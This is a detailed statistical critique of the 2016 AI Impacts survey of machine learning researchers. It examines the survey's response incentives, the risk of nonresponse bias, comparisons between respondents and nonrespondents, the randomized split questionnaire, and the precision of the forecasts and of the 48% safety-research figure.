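For the 2023 round, the team dropped the one-in-ten chance and offered everybody $50 or an equivalent donation for a survey with an estimated median length of 16 minutes. It first tested the offer with two groups, each 5% of its list or about 1,000 people, and offered the reward to only one of them. Grace and colleagues write that the response rate was "substantially higher" in the group offered the reward, but they don't give the figures. The team then extended the offer to everyone.

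Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on an online forum, where a commenter called lilly argued that the team had spent its money badly. Only 15% of those contacted had answered, and lilly suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. Lilly estimated that the team had spent $138,000 on payments and argued that it could instead have offered $100 each to 4,000 people picked at random. Even if the response rate had doubled to 30%, which lilly doubted, the team would have paid 1,200 people a total of $120,000.

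On questions that everyone answers, the smaller sample would be only slightly less precise. If 40% of respondents hold some view, the standard error of that percentage is about 0.9 points with 2,778 respondents and 1.4 points with 1,200. The extra half point is worth accepting to remove a bias of five or ten points.

The argument depends on $100 raising the response rate. If the rate had stayed at 15%, the team would have had 600 respondents and just as much reason to worry about bias. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace's account also fits poorly with the 2023 test, in which offering $50 raised the response rate. That test is better evidence on whether payment helps, because it was randomized and Grace gave no numbers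 for the $100 offer, but it doesn't show that $100 would do better than $50.

A large sample is more valuable when each person answers only some of the questions. In 2023 each narrow task received about 250 forecasts. With 1,200 respondents, each would have received about 108, and the standard error of a 40% share would have risen from 3.1 points to 4.7. The 2016 counts were much smaller, with only 24 forecasts for some milestones. The table shows what larger payments would have meant for a team with $8,800 to spend. Its figures are calculated on the assumption that the number of forecasts per milestone shrinks in proportion to the sample.

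| Reward per respondent | Respondents that $8,800 pays for | Forecasts for the smallest milestone | Cost of paying 352 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in ten of $250 | 352 | 24 | $8,800 |
| $25 | 352 | 24 | $8,800 |
| $50 | 176 | 12 | $17,600 |
| $100 | 88 | 6 | $35,200 |
| $250 | 35 | 2 | $88,000 |

With six forecasts per milestone, one eccentric respondent could move an average by years. So Lilly's proposal would have been bad for the 2016 team unless they had asked about far fewer milestones or raised several times as much money.

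The team could have combined the two approaches by surveying everyone cheaply and then paying a random group of non-respondents much more. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended the 2023 survey in the same discussion, agreed that offering a smaller group more money could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. Some experimental evidence supports saving part of the money for a second attempt. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive* reports that $2 in cash followed by another $3 produced a higher response rate and less nonresponse bias than $5 at the start.

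If the 2016 team had offered $100 each to 100 randomly chosen non-respondents and 40 had accepted, it would have spent $4,000, less than half the cost of the main payments. The standard error on a percentage near 50 would have been about 8 points, small enough to detect a large difference between respondents and non-respondents but too large to measure a modest one.

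## The 21% response rate and the risk of nonresponse bias

Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers, and 352 of them (21.5%) responded. The survey has nonresponse bias if the respondents' answers differ from those that everyone contacted would have given. A low response rate allows such a difference but doesn't show that there is one. If the 1,282 who didn't respond held the same mix of views as the 352 who did, their absence made the results less precise but didn't bias them.

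Two other counts of the respondents have been published. The paper's comparison of respondents with nonrespondents includes 406 respondents. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, charts the answers of 355 researchers to the question about AI's long-run impact, three more than the paper's total of 352 for the whole survey. Neither source explains the discrepancy. Later sources use 352, including AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and Zhang and colleagues, who recontacted the 2016 respondents in 2019. Even with 406 respondents, the response rate would be only 25%.

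### How nonresponse turns into bias

For any question with a numerical answer, the bias in the average is

$$\text{bias} = (1 - r)\,(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N),$$

where $r$ is the response rate, $\bar{y}_R$ is the respondents' mean and $\bar{y}_N$ is the mean the nonrespondents would have given. The formula follows from the fact that the mean for everyone contacted is $r\,\bar{y}_R + (1 - r)\,\bar{y}_N$. Subtracting this from the respondents' mean leaves the expression above. In 2016, $1 - r$ was 0.785, so nearly four-fifths of any difference between respondents and nonrespondents became error in the results. If there was no difference, there was no bias.

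The formula also works for percentages, because a percentage is the mean of ones and zeros. One of the survey's most quoted percentages comes from a question about whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now. In the paper, 48% of respondents wanted more priority and 12% wanted less.

If the 48% applies to all 352 respondents, 169 of them wanted more priority for safety research. Without any assumption about the 1,282 nonrespondents, the share among all 1,634 people contacted could be anywhere from 10% (169 people), if no nonrespondents agreed, to 89% (1,451 people), if all of them did. AI Impacts nonetheless writes on its results page that "nearly half of researchers" want more safety research. The paper more precisely attributes the 48% to respondents.

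### What modest assumptions do to the range

The ends of that range are implausible because they require response rates to depend on opinion far more than they would in any real survey. For the true share to be 10%, every researcher on the list who wanted more safety research must have answered, while only one in eight of the others did.

A milder assumption is that the share among nonrespondents was within 10 points of the respondents' 48%. The bias would then be at most 7.8 points, and the share among everyone contacted would be between 40% and 56%. If the two groups differed by up to 20 points, the range would be 32% to 64%.

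It may be easier to judge how much a person's opinion affects their chance of answering. If people who want more safety research are $k$ times as likely to answer as everyone else, and make up a share $s$ of the respondents, their share of everyone contacted is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1 - s)}.$$

The table applies this to the 48%, keeping the overall response rate at 21.5%.

| How likely people who want more safety research are to answer, compared with others | Their response rate | Others' response rate | Their true share |
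|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 44% | 15% | 24% |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 16% | 32% |
| One and a half times as likely | 27% | 18% | 38% |
| Equally likely | 22% | 22% | 48% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 18% | 27% | 58% |
| Half as likely | 16% | 32% | 65% |

The "nearly half" figure is therefore reliable only if researchers' opinions had little influence on whether they answered. Even if those who wanted more safety research were three times as likely to answer as the others, they would still be a substantial minority of these researchers.

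### Does a low rate predict a large bias?

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, collected 59 studies whose designs allowed estimates of the bias. According to the survey methods blog *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), the studies supplied 959 estimates, and the correlation between response rate and bias was very weak. The blog also reports that Brick and Tourangeau reanalyzed the data using one overall bias score per survey, and that their results depended somewhat on how they calculated the score. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, call nonresponse rates "poor indicators" of nonresponse error.

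This is consistent with the formula, which multiplies the nonresponse rate by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. That difference varies a great deal between surveys and between questions, and it can grow as the response rate rises. Suppose half of the 100 people on a list are worried about AI. If 12 worried people and 8 others answer, the survey finds 60% worried, which is 10 points too high. If an appeal then brings in 15 more worried people, the response rate rises from 20% to 35%, but the survey finds 77% worried, which is 27 points too high. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on scientific questions, rejects the idea that surveyors could cure nonresponse bias simply by working harder to raise response rates.

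The 21% response rate by itself is weak evidence that the 2016 results are wrong, and no evidence that they are right. The studies in the collection show that low-response surveys are often accurate, but none of them covered what machine learning researchers think of AI. The formula also implies that a survey can be accurate on one question and badly off on another, because the difference between respondents and nonrespondents can vary by question. In 2016, for example, researchers' willingness to take part might have been unrelated to their forecasts for laundry-folding robots but strongly related to their views on extinction.

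### The comparison with nonrespondents

The 2016 team didn't have the nonrespondents' opinions, but it collected other facts about a random sample of 399 of them, and about 406 respondents, from academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. The *p*-value in the table below is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike. The last column estimates the makeup of the whole list by combining the groups in proportion to the response rate. These estimates are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper.

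| | Respondents | Nonrespondents | *p*-value | Everyone contacted (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 | 4,143 |
| Mean of log citations | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 6.3 |
| Mean years in field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 | 10.6 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 | 9.0% |
| Men | 91.9% | 84.2% | 0.001 | 85.9% |
| Gender not found | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.048 | 5.1% |
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.283 | 33.5% |
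| Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.284 | 24.4% |
| North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.307 | 22.8% |
| Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.721 | 6.5% |
| Other regions | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.000 | 1.3% |
| Region not found | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.070 | 11.6% |

Grace and colleagues describe the differences in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin as small. However, six of the twelve *p*-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the *p*-value for years in the field is far below it.

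The 2.5-year gap in experience between respondents and nonrespondents is statistically significant but small. A *p*-value measures how hard a difference is to explain by chance, not how large it is, and with about 400 people in each group, even a small difference can have a low *p*-value. Judging by the test statistic the paper reports, the gap is roughly 0.28 standard deviations. If one picked a respondent and a nonrespondent at random, the nonrespondent would be the more senior about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

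The other two differences are harder to call small. Nonrespondents had 65% more citations on average. The gap is similar in the log figures, which reduce the influence of a few very famous people, with typical counts of about 365 for respondents and 600 for nonrespondents. Women were nearly twice as common among nonrespondents as among respondents. About 13% of the women on the list and 23% of the men responded, but these estimates are rough because there were only about 22 women in one group and 40 in the other.

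The team failed to find gender or undergraduate region more often for nonrespondents than for respondents, and there seems to be less information about nonrespondents online. It ignored missing data when averaging citations and years in the field, so those averages cover only the people whose data it could find.

### Whether these differences could move the forecast

The paper concludes that it can "rule out large bias due to the demographic variables we measured". A trait can bias a forecast only if it is more common in one group, respondents or nonrespondents, than in the other, and people with the trait answer differently from people without it. No trait clearly meets both conditions in the paper's data, which supports its conclusion. Citations, seniority and gender differ between the groups but don't predict HLMI dates. Region does predict them, but it barely differs between the groups.

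Citations and seniority had no statistically significant effect in the team's regression, but their true effects may not be zero. People on the whole list were more cited than the respondents, by about 0.18 standard deviations, and more senior, by about 0.22. In the regression, more citations went with slightly earlier HLMI dates and more seniority with slightly later ones. If the estimates were exactly right, correcting for citations would shorten the forecast time to HLMI by about 2% and correcting for seniority would lengthen it by about 2%, so the two corrections roughly cancel. Even at the far end of the margin of error, neither would change the forecast by more than about 8%, or less than four years on a forecast of 45 years.

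So few women responded that the regression gives almost no information about how their dates differed from men's. It estimates that women's dates were about 22% earlier, with a margin of error from 64% earlier to 68% later. Women made up about 9% of the list and 5% of the respondents, so even if their dates were really twice as late as men's, weighting women by their share of the list would move the average by only 2% or 3%.

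Region is the trait to worry about. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years among respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and within 74 years among those with degrees from North America. The two most common countries were about as far apart, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. In the regression, the difference between Asia and North America was highly significant even after the team accounted for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. (The team used undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents now study or work elsewhere.)

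The gap was 64 years for full automation of labor and between 0.4 and 15 years for the four occupations. The row labels in the paper's table of occupation forecasts seem to be mixed up, since the table puts the automation of truck drivers decades later than the main text does, but Asian respondents expected automation earlier in every row. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of authors in 2019 and found the gap again. Those who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, although the difference was no longer statistically significant when the model also included survey features such as question wording.

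With a gap this large, a survey of mostly Americans would have produced a very different headline forecast from a survey of mostly Chinese researchers, but the regional mix of the 2016 respondents was close to that of the full list. People with Asian degrees made up 30.5% of respondents and an estimated 33.5% of the list, and people with North American degrees made up 25.4% and 22.8%. Correcting for the difference raises the Asian share of these two groups from 55% to 59%. This lowers the weighted average of their forecasts, 30 years for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group, from 50 years to 48.

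A calculation that uses the regression to include all the regions moves the date even less, making it about 3% earlier, or a little over a year on a 45-year forecast. Both calculations average dates, while the paper averages probability curves, so neither reproduces its method exactly. Sampling error in the comparison is a bigger concern. The Asian share could plausibly have been 10 points higher among nonrespondents than among respondents, rather than 4. If it was, and the North American share was 10 points lower, correcting the mix would make the HLMI forecast about 8% earlier, or nearly four years.

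Some evidence suggests the correction should go in that direction. When Zhang and colleagues wrote to the 2016 respondents again, 84 of the 352 replied. People with Asian degrees were 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't, though the difference was no longer significant after controlling for other traits. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace reports that people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely as average to answer the 2023 round. The 2016 figures imply about 91%. This suggests that the 2016 date is slightly too late, by an amount that is tiny compared with the disagreement among respondents.

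The paper's regression covers only HLMI dates, so it can't show whether seniority or gender affected views on safety research. For gender and region, though, the possible bias can be limited without a regression. Correcting the gender mix would move about 6% of the weight from men to women and people of unknown gender, and correcting the regional mix would also move about 6%. Even if the groups disagreed completely, neither correction could change the 48% by more than about six points. Citations and seniority have no such limit, but respondents and nonrespondents overlap so much on both that a large change would require junior and senior researchers to disagree strongly. The paper's conclusion therefore holds for the traits it measured.

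### Traits the team couldn't look up

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out bias from unmeasured variables. These include whether a researcher worries about AI, finds such worries silly, or enjoys speculating about the future, which a LinkedIn profile doesn't show. Most people who distrust the survey are concerned about these variables.

Suppose that 30% of the 1,634 researchers wanted more safety research, and that 34.5% of that group answered the survey but only 16% of the others did. The team would have received the same 352 answers, with the same 48% in favor of more safety research. If those views were unrelated to age, gender, citations and country, the comparison with nonrespondents would also have had the same result. Reweighting by region or seniority couldn't have detected the problem, because researchers who wanted more safety research would have been overrepresented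 to the same degree in every region and age group.

The paper reports that 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry (some presumably did both), but its comparison with nonrespondents doesn't cover where they worked. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia. If this was also true in 2016, people at technology companies were underrepresented. The published data don't show whether their forecasts differed from those of academics.

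The direct way to address nonresponse bias is to ask nonrespondents what they think. Müller and Bostrom tried this but got only three answers, and the 2016 team reports no similar attempt. Grace wrote in 2017 that researchers who hadn't answered outnumbered those who had by nearly four to one, and said of their views, "we don't know".

### Do the concerned answer more often?

Critics have suggested that nonresponse could bias the results in more than one way. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the risk. People who are excited about AI may also be more likely to respond, which would make the predicted dates too early. Müller and Bostrom similarly feared that researchers who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea would ignore their survey. These biases could both be present and wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different questions.

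The most detailed exchange took place under Grace's forum post about the 2023 round. To support the suspicion that unconcerned researchers hadn't opened the survey, lilly wrote that response rates below about 70% are generally thought to raise concerns about bias, that leading medical journals expect at least 60%, and that a computer science professor had found the reported level of concern higher than among colleagues. The medical threshold is the weakest of these points, because response rates predict bias poorly. The professor's impression is some evidence, but colleagues and friends are a much less systematic sample than the survey's.

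Paul Christiano replied by estimating how much bias was plausible. In 2023, about 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a similarly bad outcome. He calculated that if concerned people were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 20%. He thought a threefold effect was implausible, and that even a twofold one would be surprising, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5 to 1, and he expected views on risk to matter no more than that, which would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

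He also cited the piranha problem, a statistical argument that an outcome can't have many large, independent causes because their effects would interfere with one another. If an opinion the invitation didn't mention could double a person's chance of answering, dozens of other traits should have similar effects, but they can't all have effects that large.

If researchers on one side of the question had been 1.5 times as likely to respond in 2016 as those on the other, the true share who wanted more safety research would be between 38% and 58%. Judging by the 2016 gender figures, men were about 1.8 times as likely to respond as women, though the margin of error is wide, and nothing in the invitation is known to have appealed especially to men. Large ratios can therefore arise without an obvious mechanism, and a twofold effect of opinion on response rates is less far-fetched for 2016 than it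 would seem from Christiano's argument.

### AI Impacts' replies

In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the survey against the charge that worried researchers are overrepresented among respondents and inflate its risk estimates. Most of the evidence comes from 2023, so each reply needs checking against the 2016 survey.

The dedicated AI safety community may be too small to have biased the results much. In 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly everyone in that community would presumably have chosen this answer. The closest question in 2016 asked how much respondents had thought about when HLMI would arrive, and 8% chose "a great deal". If all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the share of respondents who wanted it from 48% to 43%. This addresses the worry that activists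 flooded the survey, but not the possibility that the many people with a mild interest in the subject might be slightly more inclined to answer.

Some people also decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let nonrespondents explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who did so mentioned consequences they feared from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts suggests that such motives might account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, but doubts the figure is that high. If 10% of the 2016 nonrespondents had refused for such reasons, none of them wanted more safety research, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true share wanting more safety research would be 44%.

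Recognition of the survey or of AI Impacts is less of a worry for 2016 than for later rounds. There was no earlier round to remember, and Grace describes AI Impacts as "extremely non-famous" at the time. She varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, but she changed other things too and says it wasn't a careful experiment.

The reply to concerns about dropout is weaker for 2016 than for 2023. In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents who answered at least one question reached the end. In 2016, according to Grace, three-quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the question about extinction and other long-run outcomes. Unlike the 2023 figure, the 2016 figure includes people who agreed and then left without answering anything. About 15% of people who looked at the 2023 questions answered none, so roughly 81% of those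 who looked reached the end. The 2016 losses were still somewhat larger, and they happened well before the end of the questionnaire.

AI Impacts shows that dropouts could hardly have affected the median risk estimate in 2023. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned, the true median would be at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers, which was also 5%. In the same worst case for 2016, when a quarter dropped out, the true median would be at the 33rd percentile. It is unlikely that everyone who dropped out was unconcerned, since people also leave for unrelated reasons, but the published 2016 median of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is much less robust to dropouts than the 2023 figure.

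AI Impacts' best argument against nonresponse bias comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Someone who can't remember considering the impact of smarter-than-human machines probably didn't take the survey out of concern about it. In 2023, these respondents and those who had thought about it only "a little" gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group, so people with a strong prior interest didn't produce that figure.

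A median can stay at a round number while the answers around it change a lot, so the test is less reassuring about figures like the 48%, which move whenever the mix of respondents does. The test also can't detect people who had barely thought about AI risk but found the topic ridiculous when they saw it and closed the survey. The 2016 data allow a version of the test, because a third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive.

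Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate. Christiano suggests relying more on comparisons between questions than on the level of any one answer. If enthusiasts are overrepresented and expect everything 20% sooner, the dates will be wrong, but the milestones will stay in the same order. The 2016 finding that researchers expect machines to fold laundry decades before they do publishable mathematics could therefore hold despite considerable selection bias. The 48% figure is more vulnerable, because a ten-point bias from who answered would make it wrong by ten points.

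## How questions were divided at random among respondents

Nobody could have answered the whole 2016 questionnaire in the 12 minutes estimated on the consent page. Based on AI Impacts' printout, the full questionnaire requires about 150 answers, which would leave less than five seconds for each. That count includes only one of the two wordings of the questions about dates and excludes the optional comment boxes. The milestones account for 96 of the answers, because each of the 32 tasks needs three numbers.

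The team gave each person a random part of the list of questions, a method that survey researchers call a split questionnaire. Someone who started with the HLMI question had about 35 answers to give in 12 minutes, or one every 20 seconds. At that pace the full list would have taken 50 minutes. The team could also have kept to 12 minutes by asking everyone about the same four milestones and dropping the other 28. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts explains that it sends most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents so that it can ask more questions. This describes the 2023 round, but AI Impacts adds that the other rounds were very similar.

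### Random questions, self-selected people

Random selection decides which people enter a survey. The 2016 respondents chose for themselves whether to answer. If the team had instead picked 352 AI experts at random and all of them had answered, their views would have matched those of AI experts in general, within a calculable margin of error.

Questions were assigned to respondents at random, so the 30 people who forecast laundry folding and the 31 who forecast publishable mathematics differed from the other respondents only by chance, apart from any effect of people skipping questions or leaving the survey. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would fold laundry within 5.6 years and produce publishable mathematics within 43.4 years. One can be fairly sure that this gap didn't arise because people who expected slower progress happened to get the mathematics question.

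Any bias in who answered the survey carries over into every group. AI Impacts writes in the *FAQ* that the people who answer each question are "an unbiased sample of the larger population". That is true if the population is everyone who took the survey, but not if it is everyone who was invited.

Assigning questions at random also leaves some with few answers, which readers can misinterpret. According to AI Impacts, some readers of the 2023 results thought respondents had skipped questions that most had never been shown. Skipping biases the results if, for example, people who find a question absurd leave it blank. Withholding a question at random doesn't cause this bias because it reduces answers from every kind of respondent equally.

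### Reconstructing the seven parts

The printout contains only some of the rules the software used to choose questions, so parts of the structure have to be inferred. The most useful clue is the label on each block of questions, such as "4 of 7". Three blocks have that label, so each respondent presumably saw only one of them. The table gives the most likely reconstruction.

| Part | Subject | What each respondent received | Basis |
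|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines doing all human work | HLMI (most people) or occupations | Stated |
| 2 | Intelligence explosion | Some or all of three questions | Inferred |
| 3 | Long-run impact | The same question for everyone | Inferred |
| 4 | Inputs to progress, progress in one's own area, or disagreements about AI | One of the three blocks | Inferred |
| 4 | Inputs to progress, for those who got that block | Three of five questions | Stated |
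| 5 | Milestones | Four of 32 | Stated |
| 6 | Russell's argument or the priority of safety research | One of the two | Inferred |
| 7 | Background | The same questions for everyone | Inferred |

The entry for part 2 is inferred from a passing remark on AI Impacts' results page, where AI Impacts reports correlations between the intelligence explosion questions "among people who received both of a pair". This wording suggests that not everybody received all three questions.

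The reconstruction may not apply to the earliest respondents. The printout's title includes the number 16-05-17, apparently the date 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first answers came in. AI Impacts also notes that a few people may have answered a slightly different version of one intelligence explosion question in an initial round, and it leaves those answers out.

### Checking the reconstruction against the counts

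If the team divided respondents equally among the three blocks of part 4, each block should have about 117 of the 352 respondents. The five questions on inputs to progress received 71, 64, 71, 68 and 59 answers, a total of 333, or 111 people if each answered three. The block on disagreements had 118 people, so both blocks had close to a third of the respondents.

The number of responses to part 6 is also consistent with showing it to half the respondents. Grace and colleagues' paper on the later rounds reports that 167 people answered the 2016 question on the priority of safety research. Half of 352 is 176, and assigning each person at random could easily produce a difference of nine.

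The milestone counts match the expected numbers less closely. If all 352 respondents had each answered for four milestones, there would have been 1,408 forecasts, or 44 per milestone. The counts that Grace and colleagues list range from 24 to 52, with an average of 37.5, and add up to 1,200, the total that 300 people answering for four milestones each would have produced.

The 167 answers in part 6 suggest that roughly 334 people got past the milestones, so the other 52 people probably hadn't left by then. More likely, some respondents left individual milestones blank, or the team discarded answers it couldn't use. (In the 2022 round, AI Impacts ignored some logically impossible answers, such as a probability that fell as the number of years rose.) People may well have skipped the hardest forecasts. In 2023, the question skipped most often was the number of years until machines could do the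 job of an AI researcher.

Chance is enough to explain why some milestones received more forecasts than others. If the software drew four milestones at random for each of 300 people, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 5.8, and the actual figure is 6.5. The milestone for the computer game StarCraft has the lowest count, 24, but with 32 milestones, at least one would fall that low by chance about a quarter of the time. The software apparently did not keep the groups equal, since StarCraft would then have had 37 or 38 forecasts.

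The 2017 paper says only that most participants got the HLMI question, so part 1 can't be checked in the same way. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. If the 2016 survey divided people in the same proportions, about 240 answered the HLMI question and about 110 answered the one about full automation.

### The precision of single questions

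For a percentage, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share who gave an answer and $n$ is the number of people who answered the question. The margin is largest when $p$ is 50%, which the table assumes. Because $n$ is under a square root, a question with a ninth as many answers is about a third as precise, so 40 answers give a margin of 15 points and 350 give one of 5.

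| Question | Answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | 355 | 5 |
| Priority of safety research | 167 | 8 |
| Disagreements about AI | 118 | 9 |
| Inputs to progress, largest group | 71 | 12 |
| Inputs to progress, smallest group | 59 | 13 |
| Milestone with the most answers | 52 | 14 |
| Average milestone | 38 | 16 |
| Milestone with the fewest answers | 24 | 20 |
| Average milestone, one wording only | 19 | 22 |
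| Milestone with the fewest answers, one wording only | 12 | 28 |

The last two rows assume that half of each group saw each wording. In a group of 24, it could easily have been that 15 people saw one wording and only 9 saw the other.

The widely quoted 48% who wanted more priority for safety research were about 80 of 167 people. Chance determined who got the question, so asking only some respondents adds modest noise but no bias. The margin of error is 8 points, which gives a range of 40% to 56%, still far above the 12% who wanted less priority. This margin assumes a random draw from a very large group. For estimating what all 352 respondents would have said, it shrinks to between 5 and 6 points, because 167 people are nearly half of them. Neither margin accounts for nonresponse, which could shift the result by more.

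Small groups matter more for the milestones, where much of the interest is in the order. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 38 years between laundry and mathematics, but 14 of the 32 milestones have median dates between 7 and 10 years away, including transcribing speech (7.8 years), working as a telephone banking operator (8.2), assembling LEGO (8.4) and writing a high-school essay (9.6). Each of these received about 40 answers, so their order probably depends a good deal on chance.

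The team could have got more precise forecasts by asking about fewer tasks. Spreading the same 1,200 answers over eight milestones would have given each one 150 answers, with a margin of error of 8 points. Covering 32 tasks, however, was better for learning how researchers saw the field as a whole, and it gave later readers more predictions to check.

### Pairs of questions that few people saw together

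A survey in which everyone answers everything can show how opinions go together, for example whether the people who expect machines to write novels soon also expect them to write pop songs soon. Splitting the questionnaire destroys most of this information. Any four milestones contain six pairs, and 32 milestones contain 496, so the chance that a respondent saw a given pair is

$$\frac{6}{496} \approx 1.2\%.$$

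This comes to about four people out of 352. Dividing them between the two wordings would have left about two for each, too few to estimate a correlation.

Small overlap is much less of a problem for the questions on inputs to progress. The 111 people who got these questions each saw three of the five, so about 30% of them, or 33 people, saw any given pair. AI Impacts published correlations for these questions, but they are rough because each is based on about 33 people.

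The milestone answers can still support a cruder analysis. One could measure how much earlier or later each person's dates were than other people's for the same tasks, then average the differences over their four milestones. That would give about 300 people a score for general optimism to compare with their HLMI forecasts. It wouldn't show whether forecasts for novels and pop songs in particular are correlated.

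To preserve some of the pairs, the team could have sorted the milestones into eight fixed sets of four and given each person one set. About 38 people would then have answered both questions in each of the 48 pairs that fall within a set, and nobody would have answered both in any of the other 448. But each task would always have appeared with the same three others. If a very hard task makes the one beside it look easy, a fixed set would repeat that distortion for everyone who received it, whereas random sets let it largely average out.

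Respondents who were assigned one block of questions did not see the alternative block. If the reconstruction of part 6 is right, nobody who judged Russell's argument also rated the priority of safety research, so the survey can't show whether people who found the argument important also wanted more safety research.

The survey's strangest result, that full automation of labor was expected much later than HLMI, also compares answers from different random groups. Nobody gave both dates in part 1, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. Because the groups were formed at random and the gap is large, the way of asking must have affected the answers. Someone who answered both questions in a row might have noticed the conflict and changed one of the dates. The 2022 round produced a smaller puzzle of this kind, in which a narrower risk of extinction got a higher median than a broader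 one. AI Impacts remarked that answers from different random groups had "no logical requirement" to cohere.

Comparisons between parts of the questionnaire need care. The 2017 paper's timeline combines HLMI, occupations and milestones, although they come from three sets of questions. Grace warns that readers might conclude from it that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics research. The mathematics item is a narrow task, proving theorems, while "AI researcher" is a whole occupation, and Grace would expect an occupation to be automated later than a task with a similar name. The AI researcher question also belongs to the set that produced the very late dates for full automation.

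### The order of the questions

All respondents went through the seven parts in roughly the same order, which kept later material from influencing some earlier answers. They estimated when HLMI would arrive before they read anything about intelligence explosions or extinction, and they judged its long-run impact before they could see Russell's argument.

Part 2 was more likely to influence answers to the impact question. Just before that question, respondents might read an argument that AI systems doing their own research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Considering this argument may make extreme outcomes, good or bad, seem more likely. The team could have tested for this effect by reversing the two parts for half the respondents, but nothing in the printout indicates that it did. If part 2 was divided at random, a partial test would be to compare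 the impact answers of people who read the argument with those of people who didn't.

The occupations questions also had a fixed order, with full automation of labor last. Respondents dated it just after thinking about which job would be hardest to automate. Some of the difference from HLMI may come from these earlier questions, and some from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Everyone who dated full automation had answered the questions in the same order, so the survey can't separate the two effects. A third group that dated full automation without being asked about other occupations would have made that possible.

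Part 1 could also have affected later answers. People who started with the occupation questions did not see the definition of HLMI until part 2, after they had thought about surgeons and salespeople. Because the team assigned the starting block at random, comparing the two groups' answers to later questions would show whether the starting block affected them.

### Comment boxes

The team wanted to know how people understood the questions and why they answered as they did, but a comment box after every question would have made the survey much longer. It therefore showed most of the boxes to random groups of about 10% of respondents. One box asked how the respondent had interpreted the question, and another, shown to a different group, asked which considerations had been important. If 240 people estimated when HLMI would arrive, about 24 could comment on its meaning and about 24 others on their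 reasons. For a block that only a third of respondents received, about 12 people saw each box. The boxes were optional, so the number of actual comments must be lower.

A single random number for each person seems to have determined who saw the boxes asking for reasons. People with numbers between 30 and 40 got the box after the HLMI questions, and those with numbers between 10 and 20 got it after the milestone questions. So nobody explained both an HLMI date and a milestone date, and the comments can't show whether people reasoned about the two in the same way.

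The comments are too few to measure how common an opinion is, but they can show that a question is flawed. If five of 24 people say they took HLMI to include robots accepted as friends, the definition needs revising.

There were more written answers in the block on disagreements, where the main survey included an open question. The question asked for the most important misunderstandings behind people's concerns about AI risk, and 74 of the 118 people in the block wrote something. In a post about the replies, Grace (2017) conceded that the question "might have been a bit broad", since it covered both Russell's concerns and reporters' fears of killer robots. She also thought the three categories about overestimating current AI expressed the same view, that systems do well on a few examples but often fail on slight variations of them. These comments led her to conclude tentatively that general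 AI was further away than she had believed.

### People who left partway

Random assignment makes groups alike at first, but they can become different if people then leave for reasons related to the questions they received.

Most people who quit the survey seem to have done so early. By Grace's account, three-quarters of those who agreed to take it got as far as the question about long-run impact. If the 355 people who answered that question were those three-quarters, about 470 had agreed to take the survey, and nearly 120 left during the first two parts. Few seem to have left after that. About 343 people answered part 4, judging by the two blocks with known counts, and about 334 answered part 6, judging by the safety question. Comparisons among milestones are therefore fairly safe from bias caused by people quitting, since those who left before part 5 couldn't have been reacting to the tasks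 they would have been given.

The split between HLMI and occupations is more exposed to bias from people giving up. Respondents had to give three numbers for the HLMI question, but 18 numbers and the name of an occupation for the occupations questions. Suppose a third of people doubted that machines would ever do all human work, and half of these doubters gave up when they saw the occupations page, while nobody gave up on the HLMI question. Doubters would then be 33% of the HLMI group but only 20% of the occupations group. Doubters presumably give late dates, so losing them would make the occupations dates too early, and the true gap between the two groups would be even larger than the published one. If optimists gave up instead, the published gap would be too large.

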